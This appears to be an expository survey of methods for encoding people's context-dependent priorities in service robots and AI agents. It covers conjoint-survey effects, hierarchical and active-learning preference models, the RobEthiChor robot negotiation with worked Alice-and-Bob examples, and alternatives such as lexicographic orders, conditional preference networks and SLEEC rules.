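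Person trade-off questions can also compare benefits smaller than saving a life. *Are health gains to children and adolescents more important than health gains* (Peasgood, De Silva Perera and Chen, 2026) used them with 2,098 Australians to compare different kinds of health gain for people under 25 with gains for adults. The kind of gain matters because someone who gives priority to children when saving lives may not do so when relieving pain.

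### Average effects in percentage points

Many of the surveys about vaccines, hospital beds and self-driving cars express the influence of age in percentage points. The usual measure is the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes and the others stay the same. For old age,

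effect = average of [P(chosen if old) − P(chosen if young)]

where the average runs over all the combinations of other attributes that the survey could show, and over the respondents. In the Dutch survey, for example, 77-year-olds were 13.6 percentage points less likely than 27-year-olds to get the intensive care bed.

Because the survey assigns attributes at random, researchers can estimate this effect by comparing averages, without using the logistic model or assuming that people add up weights. But the effect depends on the particular survey as well as on the people who took it.

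If being elderly has a fixed weight of 0.847 and the claimants are otherwise equal, old age raises the probability of going first from 50 to 70 per cent, an effect of 20 percentage points. The effect is smaller if the survey also gives one of the two claimants a medical emergency that adds 3 to their score. Old age then raises the elderly person's probability from 95 to 98 per cent if they have the emergency, and from 5 to 10 per cent if the other person has it. The average effect falls to about 4 percentage points because the emergency decides most cases, even though respondents give age the same weight as before.

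The mix of profiles also matters when attributes interact, because it changes the average effect. Suppose people give precedence to frail elderly passengers, with an effect of 30 points, and none to fit ones. If half of the elderly profiles are frail, the average effect is 15 points, and if a tenth are, it is 3 points. Researchers who want the figure to apply to a real hospital should show respondents the same mix of people who come to that hospital.

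An attribute can also have a positive effect even when most people prefer the opposite, as Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*. An invented example with five respondents and four claimants shows how.

| Order of priority | Three respondents | Two respondents |
|---|---|---|
| First | young, injured | old, injured |
| Second | old, injured | old, uninjured |
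| Third | young, uninjured | young, injured |
| Fourth | old, uninjured | young, uninjured |

Three of the five people care more about injury than age, and use age only to break ties, in favour of the young. The other two always put the old first. Across all pairs of different claimants, the first three people choose an old claimant a third of the time, and the other two do so five sixths of the time. Averaged over all five people, old claimants win 53 per cent of their comparisons and young ones 47 per cent. The effect of old age is +7 points, although most respondents would break a tie in favour of the young.

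The average effect combines the direction of people's preferences with their strength. This is useful to a hospital that wants to predict how often a public panel would choose elderly patients, because strong preferences should then count for more than preferences that only break ties. If the hospital instead wants to know whether most people support a rule of "older first, other things being equal", it should ask about pairs that differ only in age.

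### Differences between people

An average can also describe nobody in the sample. The simplest way to see how respondents differ is to split them into groups, but comparing the groups' average effects can also mislead, because each effect measures a change from a reference level. For example, two groups might choose between people aged 27, 52 and 77.

| Share of times chosen | Group one | Group two |
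|---|---|---|
| Aged 27 | 60% | 45% |
| Aged 52 | 50% | 65% |
| Aged 77 | 40% | 40% |

Both groups choose 77-year-olds equally often, but group one chooses 27-year-olds more often. The effect of being 77 rather than 27 is therefore −20 points in group one and −5 in group two, which makes group two seem kinder to the old. The shares in the table are marginal means, the average probability of choosing a profile with a given attribute. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mainly uses them to present the answers of 14,239 people who each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, and estimates them separately within subgroups. Marginal means don't depend on a reference level such as age 27, but they still depend on noise and on the other attributes in the survey.

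Splitting the sample many ways raises the risk of false discoveries. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons between subgroups that don't really differ, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will be significant at the 5 per cent level. They can reduce the risk by choosing a few comparisons before they see the data.

A system that serves individuals needs weights for each person. Keswani and colleagues had dozens of answers from each participant, but most users of a lift or a service robot will not answer that many questions. Estimates based on only a few answers are unreliable. For example, somebody who puts the elderly person first five times out of five would get an infinite weight.

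A hierarchical model handles this by estimating the individual and the population together. It assumes that people's weights are spread around a group average, usually in a bell curve, and moves each uncertain individual estimate towards that average:

person's weight = r · own estimate + (1 − r) · group average

r = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the spread of true weights between people, and s is the standard error of the estimate of one person's weight. Suppose the group average is 0.8 and τ is 0.5. After a few questions, one user's estimated weight is 2.4, with a standard error of 1. Then r is 0.2, and the model assigns the user a weight of 1.12. If the estimate is still 2.4 after many more questions but the standard error has fallen to 0.25, r rises to 0.8 and the assigned weight rises to 2.08. As the user answers more questions, the model relies more on their answers and less on the group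 average.

That assumption is least fair to people with unusual views. If a user wants the young to go first at the lift, the model will start by assuming that the user mildly favours the old. The bell curve also describes a divided population poorly, because hardly anyone may be near the average. An alternative is to look for latent classes, which are groups of people with similar weights that the model identifies from their answers. The model's estimate for a user with few answers is then likely to resemble one of several typical people instead of an average of them. Caughey, Katsumata and Yamamoto (2021) propose another approach, adapted from the models that psychologists use to score tests, because the standard analysis of average effects has important limitations for studying how respondents differ.

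Individual weights bring back the problem of scale. As *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* explains, the amount of noise in a person's choices scales all of their weights up or down together. A careful respondent may therefore seem to care more about everything than a distracted one. Some models estimate each person's consistency as well as their preferences. *Guidance or Misdirection?* (2026) describes one such model, used to test whether giving people feedback during a survey changed their preferences or only made their choices more consistent. These models depend on assumptions about the noise, so Hess and Rose's warning applies to them too. Exchange ratios are safer for comparing people, as they are for comparing contexts.

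Estimating these differences for every context soon requires more answers than anyone will give. Eight attributes in three contexts, for example, make 24 weights per person. One solution that needs fewer answers is to estimate base weights for each person but use the same shifts between contexts for everyone, at least until a person's answers show that their shifts differ.

### Choosing the next question

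Active learning reduces the number of questions by choosing each one based on earlier answers. Suppose a user would let an elderly person go first as long as the other person waits no more than five minutes. A program that starts with a possible range of 0 to 16 minutes first asks about 8. The user says no, so it asks about 4, then 6, then 5. These four questions narrow the range from 16 minutes to one. But if the user carelessly says yes to the first question, the program asks about 12, 10 and 9 minutes, and places the limit between 8 and 9 because it never returns to the range below 8.

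More sophisticated methods allow for several possible sets of preferences. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) compared two of them with asking about random pairs of patients. One method picks the pair closest to a tie under the current model. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks how probable different preferences are and picks the pair whose answer should reveal most about them. The researchers simulated 50 people in each setting, asked each between 5 and 50 questions, and measured how well the resulting model predicted 1,000 other choices.

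Both methods did better than random questions while the simulated people's preferences stayed fixed. The researchers then changed the people's weights partway through. With five attributes and a switch after ten questions to using only the most important one, the Bayesian method recovered and overtook random questions within about ten more. With ten attributes and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes worse. Both had selected their earlier questions to measure the old preferences.

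The effect of noise depended on where it came from. When the simulated people had fixed weights and noise affected only their final answer, as if they had slipped when choosing, the Bayesian method remained better than random questions even at high levels of noise. When the weights varied randomly from one question to the next, as if the person kept reconsidering what matters, neither method had an advantage in most cases.

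Active learning also loses its advantage when the model doesn't match how people decide. The researchers simulated people who followed if-then rules, people who used attributes missing from the survey, and people for whom one attribute changed the weight of another, such as someone who gives more weight to a patient's dependants if the patient is young. Active learning helped less the further these people departed from a simple sum of weights.

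These results all come from simulations, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does with real people. They matter for preferences that depend on context because, if a program learns a user's weights at an airport and keeps using them to choose questions in a hospital, the move looks like a sudden change of preferences. It would be safer to record the context of every answer and start each new setting with a wide range of possible weights.

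A program that selects mostly near ties will also make people look more erratic than they usually are, because people are least consistent about those cases. Mixing in some random pairs gives a fairer picture and lets the designer check the model on questions the program did not select.

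## Ethical profiles: ranked priorities for each context in service robots

Estimating someone's weights takes many answers, which is too slow for a robot that has to choose between two strangers at a lift. One quicker method is to let people state their priorities directly. Paola Inverardi, Marco Autili, Mashal Memon and other researchers in L'Aquila, Italy, have written software that lets each user fill in an ethical profile on a phone. Users grade considerations such as "give precedence to elderly people" from 1 to 5, with separate grades for each context.

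The software has two versions. In RobEthiChor (Memon et al., 2025), two users each have their own robot, and the robots negotiate when both need something only one can use, such as a lift. In the 2026 version (Reichert et al.), a single robot is helping one person when another interrupts, and it must decide whose request comes first.

Both versions borrow a distinction between hard and soft ethics from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The engineers use hard ethics to mean laws and other binding rules, and soft ethics to mean the individual preferences that operate within them. Users can adjust only their preferences. Floridi's own distinction is slightly different. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* that his hard ethics includes moral principles that shape or challenge the law, so it can require someone to oppose an existing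 rule. His soft ethics concerns what people ought to do "over and above the existing regulation". A passenger's view about who should take the lift first is soft ethics under both definitions.

### From a profile to a score

The entries in a profile are called dispositions, a term from philosophy. A glass has a disposition to break, which shows only if someone drops it. Similarly, a person may have a disposition to give way to elderly people that shows only when an elderly person is waiting. A disposition's rank is the grade a user gives it.

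The robot also needs each user's status, stored as a list of conditions that are either true or false. A true condition activates the matching disposition. The robot then adds up the ranks of the active dispositions to get what the researchers call the ethical impact of serving that person:

Iⱼ(i, C) = Σ rankⱼ(d, C), summed over every disposition d that i's conditions activate

Here i is the claimant, j is the person whose profile supplies the ranks, and C is the context. The formula is the same as the earlier one for a claimant's score, but uses ranks instead of weights. Each user's ranks apply to both claims, so Alice's profile gives one score for Alice and another for Bob, and Bob's profile gives two more.

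The robots compare these scores through alternating offers, a standard procedure in automated bargaining. An offer contains a request and some of the sender's true conditions. The first offer reveals one condition, starting with the one that the sender ranks highest, and each later offer adds another. The receiver compares the offer with their own complete claim, using their own ranks:

U = Iⱼ(offer, C) − Iⱼ(j, C)

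If U is greater than zero, the receiver accepts and the sender goes first. If U is zero or less, the receiver refuses and makes a counter-offer, and the roles swap. If both sides run out of conditions to reveal without agreeing, the robots use a default rule such as first come, first served.

### Alice, Bob and one robot

Reichert and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an example set in a shopping centre. A robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and is in a hurry, to a toilet when Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask the way to the pharmacy.

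| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 | Alice |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 | Alice |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 | Bob |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 | neither |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 | neither |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 | neither |

By Alice's ranks, her claim scores 4 + 3 = 7 and Bob's scores 2. By Bob's ranks, her claim scores 5 + 3 = 8 and his scores 4. The person who interrupts makes the first offer, so the negotiation has two steps:

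1. The robot offers Bob's request with the condition "elderly". By Alice's ranks, U = 2 − 7 = −5, so the answer is no.
2. The robot offers Alice's request with the condition "small child". By Bob's ranks, U = 5 − 4 = 1, so the answer is yes.

The robot goes on helping Alice. It never has to use the fact that she is in a hurry, because the child is enough.

The complete scores nearly always determine the outcome before the first offer. If both profiles put the same person ahead, that person goes first, and if each profile puts its own user ahead, there is no agreement. Taking turns mainly limits how much the users reveal, but it can change the outcome when each profile puts the other person ahead. Suppose Alice had only the child to mention and ranked elderly people 4 and small children 2, while Bob ranked small children 5 and elderly people 4. Each would accept the other's first offer, so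 whoever made the first offer would go first. With one robot, the person who interrupts always makes the first offer.

(The acceptance rule printed in the 2026 paper differs slightly from the 2025 one. Read literally, it makes a receiver with only one condition quit without revealing it. This is probably a slip, since the simulated robot reached the same result whichever user interrupted.)

### The same two people in an airport and a hospital

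For their experiments, Memon and colleagues invented a different Alice and Bob and gave each two sets of ranks. Alice is a pregnant athlete with an injury. Bob is a 67-year-old retired teacher who has some health problems and speaks English as a second language. These are their ranks for the considerations that apply to either of them. A rank of 0 means that a consideration plays no part in that context.

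| Give precedence to | Alice, airport | Alice, hospital | Bob, airport | Bob, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The elderly | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| The injured | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| The pregnant | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| People with medical needs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Non-native speakers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| People with anxiety or crowd stress | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| People in a time-sensitive emergency | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
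| People in emotional distress | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

At the airport, Alice is injured, pregnant, receiving pre-natal care and stressed by crowds. Bob is elderly, has age-related health issues, is rushing to a flight and is a non-native speaker. At the hospital, Alice is also in emotional distress. Bob is no longer rushing, but he is distressed and has an injured leg. If pre-natal care and age-related health issues both count as medical needs, the scores are as follows.

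| | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| By Alice's ranks | Alice 13, Bob 10 | Alice 17, Bob 16 |
| By Bob's ranks | Alice 9, Bob 14 | Alice 14, Bob 13 |
| Outcome | no agreement | Alice goes first |

These outcomes match those that Memon and colleagues report. Both the ranks and the conditions differ between the hospital and the airport, but recalculating with one of them held constant shows that the ranks cause the change in outcome. With the hospital conditions and the airport ranks, Alice leads by 13 to 10 on her ranks and Bob leads by 12 to 9 on his, so there is still no agreement. With the airport conditions and the hospital ranks, Alice leads on both profiles.

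The outcome at the hospital depends on a single rank. Bob gives precedence for the elderly a 4 at the airport but only a 1 at the hospital, where he thinks medical needs and physical impairments should come first. If he had kept the 4, his ranks would give his own claim 16 and Alice's 14, so he would not yield, and Alice would not yield either.

### What the experiments tested

Memon and colleagues created ten such personas, which make 45 pairs. They installed the software on two small wheeled robots and ran every pair four times in each context. The robots reached an agreement in 77.8 per cent of runs for the airport and 73.3 per cent for the hospital, after 0.672 seconds on average. The results differed between the two contexts for 16 of the 45 pairs.

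Before looking at the results, one researcher worked out by hand what should happen for each pair, and a second checked the answers independently. The robots' decisions matched these answers every time. This shows that the software follows its own rules, but not that the rules produce good decisions, because the expected answers came from the same invented profiles and statuses.

The agreement rates are weak evidence of how well negotiation would work in a real airport. Repeated runs of a pair always ended the same way, so the 180 runs in each context amount to 45 cases, and 73.3 per cent means that 33 of the 45 pairs agreed. The rate also depends on how the researchers wrote the personas. If each profile were equally likely to put its own user or the other person first, at random, about three quarters of pairs would still agree, because negotiation fails only when both profiles put their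 own users first.

Reichert and colleagues tested the single-robot version in simulation with ten fictional users. They ran each of the 45 pairs twice, so that each user interrupted the other once, and all 90 results matched the answers they had worked out by hand. Decisions took between 1 and about 1.5 seconds, including roughly one second to start the components that hold the second user's data.

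Both teams also checked whether long profiles would slow the robots down. With 100 active dispositions, the two negotiating robots needed 11.5 seconds on average, mostly because they exchanged so many offers over the network. The single robot needed 1.4 to 1.6 seconds, though it ran on a laptop rather than on a robot's small built-in computer. No real person would have 100 active conditions, and the personas had eight at most.

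Neither experiment used a real person's profile, and both papers list this as a limitation. The researchers plan studies with users, which could show whether people can express their priorities as ranks and whether they accept the robot's decision when it goes against them.

### Adding ranks that give only an order

Formally, a profile only orders a user's dispositions in each context, so adding ranks, as in the earlier example of an elderly person in a hurry, can give a result that depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. With Bob's ranks for the shopping centre, a disabled person in a hurry scores 3 + 3 = 6 and goes ahead of a parent with a small child, who scores 5. If the five grades were numbered 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 instead of 1 to 5, Bob's order would be the same, but the parent would score 8 and go first.

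Bob may well have a view about which of these two people should go first, but his profile doesn't include it. The robot's answer comes from the designers' choice to use evenly spaced numbers.

One claim is ahead of a second, however we space the grades, if it meets two requirements. We must be able to pair every condition in the second claim with a different condition in the first that ranks at least as high, and at least one condition in the first must rank strictly higher than its partner or have no partner. Alice's claim in the shopping centre passes this test by Bob's ranks, because he places small children above the elderly. The comparisons at the airport and the hospital pass it too. By Bob's hospital ranks, for instance, Alice's conditions rank 4, 3, 3, 3 and 1, and his own rank 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The problem therefore does not arise in the published examples, but a robot that serves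 the public would soon meet people for whom it does, like the disabled person in a hurry.

Memon and colleagues say that the scoring follows utilitarian ethics, which judges an action by the total good it produces. They accept that their way of modelling preferences may suit their own system too closely, and they don't offer it as a general method. They also note that a scale from 1 to 5 leaves little room for differences between claims, which may have reduced the number of agreements. They think these mathematical points don't affect whether the system can reach an agreement that fits the ranks users gave.

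This is a fair defence of the negotiation procedure, which could work with any kind of score. But it does not help users when the robot has turned their ranks into a preference they don't have. Several of the same researchers have since taken a position that is hard to reconcile with adding ranks. Autili and colleagues describe ethical values as often incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure, and call for negotiation "without collapsing them into a single utility function".

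In *Don't You Agree with My Ethics? Let's Negotiate!* (2023), Memon, Scoccia and colleagues described an earlier design that stored only the order of a user's principles and did not add ranks. They proposed several ways to compare offers by the importance of the principles each offer respects. Such orderings avoid the problem of spacing. Weights estimated from choices would also avoid it, but would require asking more questions.

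### Counting the same thing twice

A sum also gives higher scores to people who fit several descriptions. Bob is elderly and has age-related health issues, so his age contributes to his score twice. Likewise, Alice is pregnant and in pre-natal care, and at the hospital she is both in emotional distress and stressed by crowds.

The software partly prevents this by counting a disposition only once, even if several conditions activate it, so two illnesses under "medical needs" count no more than one. But it doesn't detect when two different dispositions refer to much the same fact.

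This double counting can decide who goes first. If each of the three overlapping pairs at the hospital counted only once, at the higher of its two ranks, Alice's score would fall from 17 to 11 by her own ranks, and Bob's from 16 to 13. By Bob's ranks, her score would fall from 14 to 10 and his from 13 to 12. Bob would then rank ahead under both profiles, so the original decision in Alice's favour depended on how finely the designers had divided up people's troubles.

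Overlapping conditions are sometimes justified. Someone who is both old and ill may have a stronger claim than someone who is only one of these, but separate ranks for "elderly" and "medical needs" can't show how much stronger. The designers could ask users to rank common combinations or merge dispositions that usually occur together.

Reichert and colleagues acknowledge a broader form of this problem, in which designers may unconsciously build their own ethical beliefs into the list of dispositions. This could prevent users from expressing what they think. They recommend that ethicists or groups of users help write the list.

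### False claims and self-serving ranks

A user can gain a lot by exaggerating. In the shopping centre, Bob loses when his only condition is "elderly". If he falsely adds a health condition and crowd anxiety, Alice's ranks give his claim 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 and hers 7. His own ranks give both claims 8, so he doesn't yield. Under the 2025 rules, Alice gives way when he reveals the third condition.

Reichert and colleagues reply that the robot accepts only predefined kinds of emergency and checks some of them. For example, a passenger who claims to be late for a flight has to scan a boarding pass, and the robot can infer other conditions with its sensors. Beyond this, they assume that users cooperate. They propose that later versions estimate how likely a claim is to be true and adjust how far they trust each user.

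Such checks work better for age, which a birth date can prove, than for crowd anxiety, which has no document to scan. If the robot ignores every claim that it can't verify, people with invisible conditions will lose out, but accepting every claim would put honest people behind those who lie. As a compromise, the robot could multiply each condition's rank by its estimate of the probability that the claim is true. A condition that Alice ranks 5 would then add 3 points to the score if the estimate were 60 per cent, although this again treats the ranks as amounts.

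Users can also protect their own claims through their ranks, without lying about their health. If Bob gives "elderly" a 5 and everything else a 1, his claim scores 5 by his ranks and Alice's scores only 2, so he never yields to her. But Alice is still ahead by her own ranks, so they don't agree, and the default rule leaves the robot with her because she came first. If Bob were already using the robot, the same ranks would let him keep it.

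The researchers argue that their system is not egoistic, because a user's ranks apply to everyone equally. If Bob gives the elderly a 5, every other elderly person benefits when they meet him. Bob can't favour himself by name, but he can still give high ranks to descriptions that fit him. If most users did so, negotiations would usually fail, and the robots would serve people in order of arrival.

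### Privacy

The profiles and statuses contain sensitive information about people's health and moral views. In RobEthiChor, the robots exchange only conditions, not profiles. They share these one at a time and delete them afterwards. Users may also withhold any condition, although they can lose their place by doing so. For example, a pregnant woman who doesn't want to tell a stranger's robot about her pregnancy may have to wait longer.

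Revealing conditions gradually reduces disclosure the most when one side yields early. It doesn't reduce disclosure when the robots fail to agree, because they give up only after both have sent all the conditions in their users' claims. The default rule then applies. In the experiments, 22 per cent of pairs at the airport and 27 per cent at the hospital failed to agree.

With a single robot, no information has to pass between machines, but that robot holds both users' complete data at once. Reichert and colleagues keep the two sets in separate components and delete the data of the person who has to wait as soon as the negotiation ends. The result can still reveal information about the other user. If Bob learns that the negotiation ended in agreement and that Alice goes first, he can work out from his own ranks that her claim is worth more than 4 points to him. Memon and colleagues suggest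 that cryptographic methods, which let two computers calculate a result without access to each other's data, could reduce the risks in their version.

### More than two people

Reichert and colleagues propose to handle larger groups by running a negotiation for each pair and combining the results, which they note would need a further rule. But the results for the pairs may not form an order. Suppose Alice has a small child, Bob is elderly and Carol is injured, and they give these ranks.

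| Give precedence to | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| The elderly | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| The injured | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Bob yields to Alice, Carol yields to Bob, and Alice yields to Carol. Every pair agrees on who should go first, but whoever goes first passes over someone they would yield to. Each person is consistent, but a cycle arises because each comparison uses a different pair of profiles.

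### How many ranks a user has to give

RobEthiChor describes a context as a list of attributes with values, such as a location and a time. Its experiments used 17 dispositions and two locations, so a complete profile had 34 entries. Adding three times of day and two levels of crowding would produce 12 contexts and 204 entries. Five attributes with three values each would produce 243 contexts and 4,131 entries.

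Memon and colleagues acknowledge that their simple lists don't scale to complex contexts, and suggest arranging contexts in a hierarchy. A hospital ward could then use the ranks for hospitals in general unless the user changes them. Their example also shows another way to limit the number of profiles. Bob doesn't need a separate profile for each departure time, because an approaching flight changes his status to "rushing" and activates a disposition he has already ranked.

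Default ranks would save users even more work. Reichert and colleagues let a profile start from defaults and adapt over time, or develop from a user's feedback. But if most people never change the defaults, the robots will mainly negotiate between copies of the designers' preferences. Learning from feedback avoids this only if the software can tell a change of mind from an inconsistent answer.

### Where the ranks could come from

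The robot papers assume that users already have an ethical profile. Exosoul, a related project in L'Aquila, studies how to obtain one. It aims to build a "software exoskeleton" that acts for a person in dealings with digital systems. The project's first questionnaire measured personality traits and general moral outlook, such as honesty, narcissism and idealism. Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues (2022) used it to build ethical profiles in *Exosoul*. The project then gave up this approach because the results predicted people's behaviour poorly.

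*Ethical Preferences in the Digital World* (Alfieri, Donati and colleagues, 2023) describes a replacement questionnaire with 13 scenarios about what people would do in everyday situations. In one, the machine that manages the queue at a post office breaks down, and respondents say whether they would stop to help the clerk. They then grade from 1 to 5 how much four things affected their choice: consequences for others, consequences for themselves, personal experience and respect for the law. In a first trial, 88 of 122 participants finished, taking 26 minutes on average. Respondents gave personal experience high grades whatever they chose, so those grades revealed little about them.

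Answers to such questions still have to become something a machine can apply to new situations. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (2024) states that the scenarios and answers were not sufficient for this, and relies on an "oracle" to supply what is missing. The 2026 model by Donati and colleagues replaces the oracle with a fuller description of each scenario. The designer lists the relevant features of the setting, such as "private property" or "no one observing", and rates every possible action from 1 to 5 on each of four factors: consequences for others, consequences for oneself, social norms and personal experience.

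One scenario involves ripe fruit in a private park with an open gate. The designer describes taking a fruit as (1, 4, 1, 3). A respondent says that they would take one, and justifies this with the grades (1, 5, 1, 5). To check whether the justification fits the action, the model divides the sum of the smaller number in each position by the sum of the larger:

(1 + 4 + 1 + 3) / (1 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 9/12 = 0.75

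In this example, the model accepts any result above 0.7. It therefore records the person's disposition to choose an action of type (1, 4, 1, 3) when given these two options in a similar setting. If the result is 0.7 or lower, the model records nothing.

This check may discard answers from people who have thought about the question differently from the designer. For example, someone might take the fruit because it would otherwise rot and could feed a neighbour, and give the grades (5, 1, 3, 3). The result is 6/15, or 0.4, so the model excludes a sensible answer. Donati and colleagues point out that designers can change the threshold and could use different descriptions of an action for different people.

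The model handles a new situation by matching it to a recorded disposition with a similar setting and similar options. In the paper's example, a digital assistant has to decide whether to swap its user's place in a queue with that of a person in a wheelchair. The paper describes swapping as (4, 4, 4, 5) and doing nothing as (4, 4, 2, 2). Suppose the assistant's only recorded disposition is that its user would help the post office clerk, which the paper describes as (5, 2, 4, 1). By the same similarity measure, helping the clerk scores 0.61 with swapping and 0.60 with doing nothing. The four numbers barely distinguish the two options, although most people would see at once that swapping is more like helping. Donati and colleagues deliberately leave the method of matching open, and they have not yet collected data to test one.

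The result would also not fit directly into a robot's profile, because a disposition in this model links a setting to a type of action, whereas a profile ranks each kind of claimant. Scenarios in which an elderly person and an injured person compete for priority, first at an airport and then at a hospital, would come closer to what RobEthiChor requires.

*Beyond Value Elicitation* (De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti, 2025) tests a method that uses no fixed list of values. Participants played themselves in a role-playing game, in which a researcher described realistic situations and the players discussed what to do. A language model then processed records of their choices and reasons and generated a description of each player's moral outlook. To test the descriptions, the researchers gave the players new dilemmas and compared the players' answers with the model's predictions. The predictions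 were better when the researchers instructed the model to connect people's actions with their motives and their knowledge of the subject.

A written description can express things that ranks can't, such as "she gives way to old people unless they are rude to staff". But a robot can't add up descriptions, so someone would have to convert them into ranks or find another way for the robot to compare two claims.

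## Other ways to represent priorities that depend on context

Vera, who is 78 and healthy, and Tom, who is 30 and on crutches, reach a lift with room for one more person. A robot has to decide who gets in. It follows the views of its user, Nadia, who would put the elderly first at an airport and the injured first at a hospital. Summed ranks and logistic weights can both represent her view by giving each consideration a different number in each place. Other methods don't need numbers from her, or use other people's views as well as hers, and they fail in different cases.

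### Strict orders that switch with the context

Nadia could simply put the considerations in order for each place. She might choose age, injury, urgency for the airport and injury, urgency, age for the hospital. The robot compares Vera and Tom on the first consideration and moves to the next only if they tie. This is a lexicographic order, so called because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter. *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty* (2026) gives the general rule for two lists of costs, u and v:

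u comes before v if uⱼ < vⱼ for some j, and uₖ = vₖ for every k < j

A claimant gets 0 for each consideration that applies to them and 1 for each that doesn't. In the airport order, Vera is (0, 1, 1) and Tom is (1, 0, 1), so Vera goes first. In the hospital order, Vera is (1, 1, 0) and Tom is (0, 1, 1), so Tom goes first.

The spacing of grades, which causes trouble for summed ranks, doesn't affect a strict order. But lower considerations can never combine to outweigh a higher one, so Vera still goes first at the airport even if Tom is also about to miss his flight. A weighted sum can reproduce a strict order of yes-or-no considerations only if each weight is greater than the sum of all the lower ones, as with 4, 2 and 1. With the 17 considerations in RobEthiChor's profiles, the top one would need more than 32,768 times the weight of the bottom one.

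The problem is worse when aims involve quantities, such as waiting time. If the top aim is to shorten elderly people's waits, saving Vera one second outweighs saving Tom an hour. Nadia could treat differences of less than a minute as ties, but with three people waiting, this leads to the same paradox as ignoring small gaps in age.

*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) presents a planner for robots that pass through several contexts on one journey. Its example car puts travel time first on a highway, pedestrian safety first in a busy urban area, and avoiding uneven surfaces first in a construction zone. The designer ranks the aims for each context, maps every situation to a context, and ranks the contexts themselves. The robot needs the ranking of contexts when a situation belongs to two, as in a clinic inside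 an airport.

The planner finds the best plan for each context as if that context covered the whole map, then joins the plans. The joined plan can send a robot in circles, for example if the corridor's plan directs it into a lobby and the lobby's plan directs it back. The planner therefore checks whether the robot can reach its goal from every position. If not, it revises the plan for the lowest-priority context involved and works upwards until the problem disappears.

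Rustagi and colleagues tested this in three simulated tasks, with 100 trials across five versions of each. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot reached its goal.

| Task | Circles not repaired | Circles repaired | Repaired, but context map learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting underwater samples | 88.4 | 100 | 97.2 |
| Warehouse delivery | 83 | 100 | 96.4 |
| Taxi | 95.2 | 100 | 62.8 |

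In the last column, the robot had to infer which context applied where from ten demonstrations by a simulated expert. The taxi's result also varied widely between trials. None of these tasks required anyone to give way, but a robot could also infer the wrong context at the lift. If it mistakes the airport clinic for part of the terminal, it will apply the wrong order of priority without appearing to malfunction.

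Ordering the contexts is also a moral choice. In the warehouse, the context for narrow corridors with human workers comes last, so when plans clash, the robot's behaviour around those workers changes first. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing and ordering contexts raises ethical questions that their method doesn't resolve.

### Conditional preference networks

A conditional preference network stores statements such as "in a hospital, injury takes priority over age", each of which holds when all else is equal. The designer draws a box for each thing that can vary, and an arrow from one box to another when the preference about the second depends on the value of the first. Each box has a table of preferences, with a row for every combination of values of the boxes that point to it.

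For Nadia, one arrow runs from "place" to "who gets in", and the table has two rows, one for each place. She has fewer questions to answer when she leaves out arrows. Two places, three times of day and two levels of crowding make 12 contexts, but if only the place matters at the lift, she answers two questions instead of 12. If all three matter, the table needs 12 rows, and a preference with ten yes-or-no influences would need 1,024.

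To decide, the robot fills in the facts, follows the arrows, and picks the preferred option in each box. This finds the best overall outcome as long as the arrows don't form a loop and every combination of options is possible. The method can fail when the best outcome isn't available. Suppose that at the hospital Nadia wants Tom to have the place in the lift and Vera to have the robot's help with luggage. If the robot has to ride with whoever gets in, one person will receive both. Giving both to either person satisfies one preference and violates the other, so the network can't rank the two outcomes.

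Nadia could add that the lift matters more than the luggage, which settles this case. But the network still can't represent how much more it matters, so the robot can't use it to decide whether a ten-minute wait for Vera should change the answer.

### Rules with "unless" clauses

A hospital that wants one public policy, rather than a separate profile for each user, might prefer written rules. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe a way to draw them up with stakeholders. They call the results SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. The method has five stages:

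1. Identify the principles at stake, such as privacy and autonomy.
2. Match each principle to things the machine can detect or do, and write simple rules.
3. Look for ways in which following a rule could harm one of the principles.
4. Resolve conflicts by adding exceptions.
5. Check whether each exception causes new problems, and repeat.

Their example is a robot that helps people dress. The first rule is that the robot opens the curtains when the user asks. This respects the user's autonomy but can expose them, so the stakeholders add "unless the user is undressed", in which case the robot refuses and explains why. Refusing could badly upset the user, so they add a further exception: a "highly distressed" user gets the curtains opened even while undressed.

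The same procedure might produce this rule for the lift: the elderly person goes first, except in a hospital, where the injured person goes first unless someone has a medical emergency, in which case that person goes first. Under this rule, Vera goes first at the airport and Tom goes first at the hospital.

The rule is ambiguous if somebody has an emergency at the airport. If the last exception applies only to the hospital clause, Vera still goes first. If it applies to the whole rule, the person with the emergency does. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that earlier translations of "unless" into logic lead to inconsistencies, and recommends an explicit if-then-else structure instead. For the lift, the rule could be "if someone has an emergency, they go first; otherwise, if this is a hospital, the injured person does; otherwise, the elderly person does." Calinescu, Cavalcanti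 and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, reach the same result by letting the outermost exception that applies decide.

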